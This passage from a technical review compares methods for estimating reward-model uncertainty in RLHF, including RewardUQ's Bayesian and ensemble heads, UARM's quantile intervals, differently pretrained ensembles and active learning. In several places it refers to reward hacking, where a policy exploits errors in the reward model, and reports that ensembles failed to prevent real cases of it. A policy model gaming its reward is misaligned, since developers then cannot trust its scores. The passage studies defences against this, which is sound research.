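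The generic encoders were Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The reward-tuned encoders were the Skywork versions of Qwen 3, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights.

Reward-tuned encoders gave higher accuracy and CT rates. The Bayesian linear head, which can't change the features it receives, gained the most. On generic encoders, both frozen-encoder methods did worse than the LoRA and DPO methods, which adapt the language model during training and therefore depend less on the starting encoder. The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it on the smallest dataset.

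The ranking score improved less with each increase in model size, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The head ensemble also became unstable on the largest generic encoder, where the error of its confidence bounds rose sharply. *RewardUQ* concludes that the encoder's size and starting point matter most, and that most earlier studies would have gained from a reward-tuned encoder. It shows the scores for each encoder only in plots, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

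### Better uncertainty or higher accuracy?

The researchers attribute the reward-tuned encoders' advantage to both higher accuracy and a better balance of confident successes and confident errors. The ranking score can't show that the balance improved, because it rises with accuracy even if the uncertainty estimates get no better at identifying errors. The table gives the score for four made-up models.

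| Accuracy | Confident share of correct rankings | Confident share of wrong rankings | Score, $\alpha = 0$ | Score, $\alpha = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 85% | 50% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 85% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

The 85% model that is always confident has no useful uncertainty, yet with $\alpha = 0.2$ it beats the equally accurate model that is much less often confident when wrong. The calibration check wouldn't necessarily exclude it, because a model with zero-width intervals passes if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies.

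Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the direct effect of accuracy but not the effect of the reward gap. Two intervals are separate when the gap between the rewards exceeds $\beta$ times the sum of the two uncertainties. A model that gave every response the same uncertainty would still be confident only on pairs with a wide gap, which are usually ranked correctly. Its uncertainty would look informative even though the reward gap alone determined which pairs were confident. *RewardUQ* mentions the reward gap as a measure of uncertainty used in other studies, but does not include it among the four methods.

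A cleaner test would keep the rewards from one model and vary only the encoder that supplies the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* makes this fairly easy because each of its models returns a reward, a lower bound and an upper bound for every response. A developer could take the rewards from a Skywork model and the interval widths from a generic Qwen model, rescale the widths so that both encoders are confident on the same share of pairs, and count the confident errors. If the generic widths produced as few confident errors as the Skywork ones, the advantage of reward-tuned encoders would come from the rewards alone.

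### Overlap with the test data

A second worry is that a reward-tuned encoder may have been trained on some of the test data. *RewardUQ* describes no check for overlap between RewardBench and the 26 million pairs used to train the Skywork encoders. Any overlap would widen the reward gaps on the affected pairs and raise both accuracy and CT.

Reward models can also fit a benchmark's style without having seen its examples. *reWordBench* rewrote the inputs of reward models in ways that should not change which response is better, and leading models became much less accurate, sometimes worse than random guessing. Models also score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* than on the original *RewardBench*. Some of that drop must reflect harder questions, but both results suggest that an encoder's advantage on *RewardBench* may shrink on the unusual responses that a policy produces late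 in training.

Overlap could also distort the training of the heads. One of the three datasets came from Skywork, so the encoder may already have learned from those pairs. It would then separate their chosen and rejected responses unusually well, and a head trained on them would be overconfident on new text. The generic encoders' pretraining data could overlap too, but the effect would probably be smaller because those encoders did not learn which response in each pair people preferred.

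### Low uncertainty and accurate scores

A more direct way to test an uncertainty estimate is to keep only the responses with the lowest uncertainty and measure the error on those responses, which gives one point on a risk-coverage curve. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests its method, UARM, this way. All the methods it compares start from the same reward-tuned encoder, a Llama 3 reward model, so the results show how well uncertainty can work on fine-tuned features but not whether generic features would do worse.

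Unlike the Bradley-Terry models, UARM learns from numerical ratings of single responses. It works in three steps:

1. For each response, predict a range of quantiles of the rating, which cut the scale into slices with equal probability.
2. On held-out responses, find how many neighbouring slices must be joined to contain 90% of the true ratings. With 20 slices, perfect predictions would need 18.
3. For a new response, join that many slices where they are narrowest, and use the width of the result as the uncertainty.

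The table gives the mean squared error on the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty. The number in brackets is $R^2$, the share of the variation in those responses' ratings that the predictions explain. The ratings are for helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality in UltraFeedback, and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF.

| How the half was chosen | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
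|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.611 (0.357) | 1.481 (0.563) | 0.173 (0.850) |
| Dropout | 0.437 (0.369) | 0.949 (0.607) | 0.073 (0.863) |
| Ensemble | 0.433 (0.395) | 0.473 (0.632) | 0.110 (0.881) |
| UARM | 0.387 (0.543) | 0.383 (0.794) | 0.013 (0.985) |

UARM's error was 37%, 74% and 92% lower than that of a random half on the three datasets. It also beat all the other methods in the study on every measure.

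The two numbers in each cell also help show how a method gets its gain. Dividing the error by $1 - R^2$ gives the variance of the ratings in the chosen half. On HelpSteer, this variance was about 0.95 for the random half and 0.69 for the half that dropout chose, a fall of 27%. Dropout's error fell by 28%. So dropout seems to have picked responses with similar ratings, which are easier to predict, and hardly improved $R^2$. For UARM, the variance fell by only 11%, so most of its gain on HelpSteer is real. This matters because a developer worried about reward hacking needs a method that also works on responses with extreme scores.

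UARM's advantage may partly come from more accurate scores. Each method makes its own predictions, and Pan and colleagues don't report each method's error on the whole test set, so their results can't separate better selection from better prediction.

The interval is also wide where similar responses received different ratings, which can happen on familiar text, so its width doesn't measure unfamiliarity. Pan and colleagues say that it widens automatically in sparse regions, but these are sparse regions of the rating scale. Nothing in the training forces it to widen for a response unlike the training data. The guarantee of 90% coverage assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during policy training may break it. They claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they present results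 only for the offline test and leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

### Posterior variance compared with distance

*RewardUQ*'s Bayesian linear head comes closest to an outlier score. Its uncertainty is

$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the training pairs. This resembles the score $U$ of Zhang and colleagues, except that the matrix contains differences within pairs, which suits preference data better, as the theory section explains. But for a single response, the formula can make an ordinary text look highly uncertain.

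Suppose one feature records the topic, which both responses in a pair always share, and another records quality. In each of 10,000 training pairs, the responses differ by 1 in quality, and $\lambda = 0.01$, so the entry of $H$ for quality is about 10,000 and the entry for topic is only 0.01. Two new responses both have a topic value of 1, and their quality values are 2 and 0. Each has an uncertainty of about 10, almost all from the topic, so with $\beta = 0.5$ each interval extends about 5 units either side of the reward. If the head gives quality a weight of 1, the rewards differ by only 2, so the intervals overlap and the model counts as unconfident.

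But the topic cancels when the model compares the responses. The uncertainty in the *difference* between their rewards is $\sqrt{2^2/10{,}000} = 0.02$, so the ranking is almost certain. If topic values vary by about 1 among familiar responses, a value of 1 is ordinary, so a Mahalanobis distance from a reference set would not flag the responses either.

Real features rarely match exactly within a pair, so the effect will be weaker in practice. It may still help explain why the Bayesian head gained so much from reward-tuned encoders. Many of a generic encoder's features represent the prompt's content, and these widen every interval. Preference training favours features that differ between good and bad responses, so it may remove much of this noise. If so, part of the gain is a side effect of computing one interval per response, and the gain would be smaller if the uncertainty of the difference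 between the two responses' rewards were computed directly.

### Ten heads on one frozen encoder

An ensemble's spread can also act like a distance, depending on how the heads are trained. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each head near its random starting weights. The preference data move all the heads towards the same weight in directions that the data cover well. In other directions, the heads keep different random weights, so they disagree about any response that lies far out.

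The heads' rewards can also differ by a constant, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the loss. If one head gives two responses rewards of 5 and 3, and another gives them 1 and $-1$, both score the first response 2 higher than the second, but the standard deviation of each response's reward is 2.8. *RewardUQ* therefore uses a reward-centring term.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used a partly fine-tuned encoder. They trained Gemma-2B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, with one reward head on about 50,000 preference pairs and stopped when the loss reached 0.3. They then froze the encoder, added nine more linear heads, and trained only the ten heads, which have 20,480 weights in total. The resulting model takes 9.34 GB of storage, while ten separate models would have taken about 90 GB.

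On each of the four parts of RewardBench, the median variance of the ten rewards for a preferred response was above 3.8. The difference in reward between preferred and rejected responses varied a lot from head to head, so the heads' rewards differed by more than constant offsets.

Banerjee and colleagues interpret this as real disagreement about preferences, but insufficient training is at least as likely an explanation. With a frozen encoder and a linear head, the Bradley-Terry loss has no separate local minima, so with enough training all ten heads should reach nearly the same weights. These heads trained for only about 2,060 steps, with a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and fell towards zero. Each weight could move by roughly 0.01 in total, which is no larger than a typical random starting weight for a layer of this size. If the new heads started from random weights, much of their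 disagreement is probably left over from initialization. It would then grow with the norm of a response's feature vector and have little to do with the preference data.

They tested the variance by training GPT-2, a small, early language model, with a KL penalty multiplied by each response's variance, so the penalty is weighted four times as heavily for a response with variance 4 as for one with variance 1. They trained 80 policies this way and 80 with an ordinary penalty, then scored them all with the Llama 3 reward model that UARM started from. Of the policies trained with the variance, 5% did worse than the untrained model, compared with 29% of the others. The average scores, 0.34 and 0.31, were not significantly different.

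The variance made training more dependable, but this doesn't show that the variance is higher when the reward is wrong. A variance that mostly tracked the length of the feature vector might have done the same. Banerjee and colleagues report how much the heads disagree, but not whether they disagree more on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The judge may also share errors with the ensemble, since the judge and the training data come from the same line of research.

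### Ensembles with different pretraining

Heads on a shared encoder all receive the same features, so they can't disagree about a distinction the encoder has lost. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning, because they account for the limited number of preference pairs but not for uncertainty in what the model learned in pretraining. It makes the same objection to methods that compute a worst-case reward from a formula, such as AdvPO.

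Their alternative is an ensemble whose members also differ in pretraining. In the earlier example, a response lies 6 units out in style, and people give style a weight of 0.5, so the correct reward is 3. Suppose two of three encoders have lost style, while the third has kept it and its head gives it the right weight. The rewards are then 0, 0 and 3, and their standard deviation of 1.7 is a warning. Three heads on one of the encoders that lost style would all give 0, so the ensemble would show no disagreement even though the reward is wrong.

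Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members had different pretraining generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But neither kind prevented the real cases of reward hacking that they studied with human preference data, because all the members learned similar errors. Different pretraining changes which features each model starts with, but the preference data are the same. If annotators tend to choose a certain style whether or not the answer is good, every member will learn to overrate that style.

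Disagreement between reward models therefore misses errors that the preference labels encourage. Distance in a frozen encoder doesn't depend on the labels, so it could still detect a response that takes such a style to an unfamiliar extreme. Neither *RewardUQ* nor UARM tests this argument for frozen features. A frozen encoder would also need less compute than an ensemble whose members were pretrained differently.

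### Frozen features for choosing prompts

The other use of frozen features is to find gaps in the preference data. In active learning, a developer chooses which examples to send to annotators so that each label teaches the model as much as possible. A standard choice is the pair on which the members of an ensemble disagree most. If member $k$ predicts probability $p_k$ that the first response wins, and $\bar p$ is the average of the $K$ predictions, the disagreement is

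$$\mathcal{H}(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{H}(p_k), \qquad \mathcal{H}(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

This is 0.37 if two members predict 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 if both predict 0.5. In the second case, the members agree that the two responses are equally likely to be preferred, so another label would do little to improve their predictions.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) found in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* that choosing by disagreement alone selects redundant examples. Ten near-copies of one difficult prompt all look uncertain, but one label may resolve the uncertainty about all of them. The researchers therefore added a second term that favours prompts spread widely in a language model's feature space, estimating the spread from nearest-neighbour distances. A prompt adds more the farther it is from those already chosen.

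Melo and colleagues report that this reduced the number of labels needed by 33% to 68% on two popular preference datasets. The distances have the same form as an outlier score, but here a larger distance makes a prompt more likely to be added to the training data instead of penalizing it. Disagreement comes from the preference labels and measures the reward model's uncertainty, while distance measures how much a prompt differs from those already chosen.

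The saving is evidence that a language model's features capture how prompts differ, which fits their strength at detecting domain shift. It is only weak evidence that they can detect wrong rewards, because the distance depends only on the prompt. An excellent response and a disastrous one to the same prompt get the same distance. Subtracting it from the reward would lower both rewards equally and leave their order unchanged, so a penalty in reinforcement learning also needs features of the response. Distance between prompts is more useful for deciding which of the policy's outputs to send to a trusted judge when there are too many to check.
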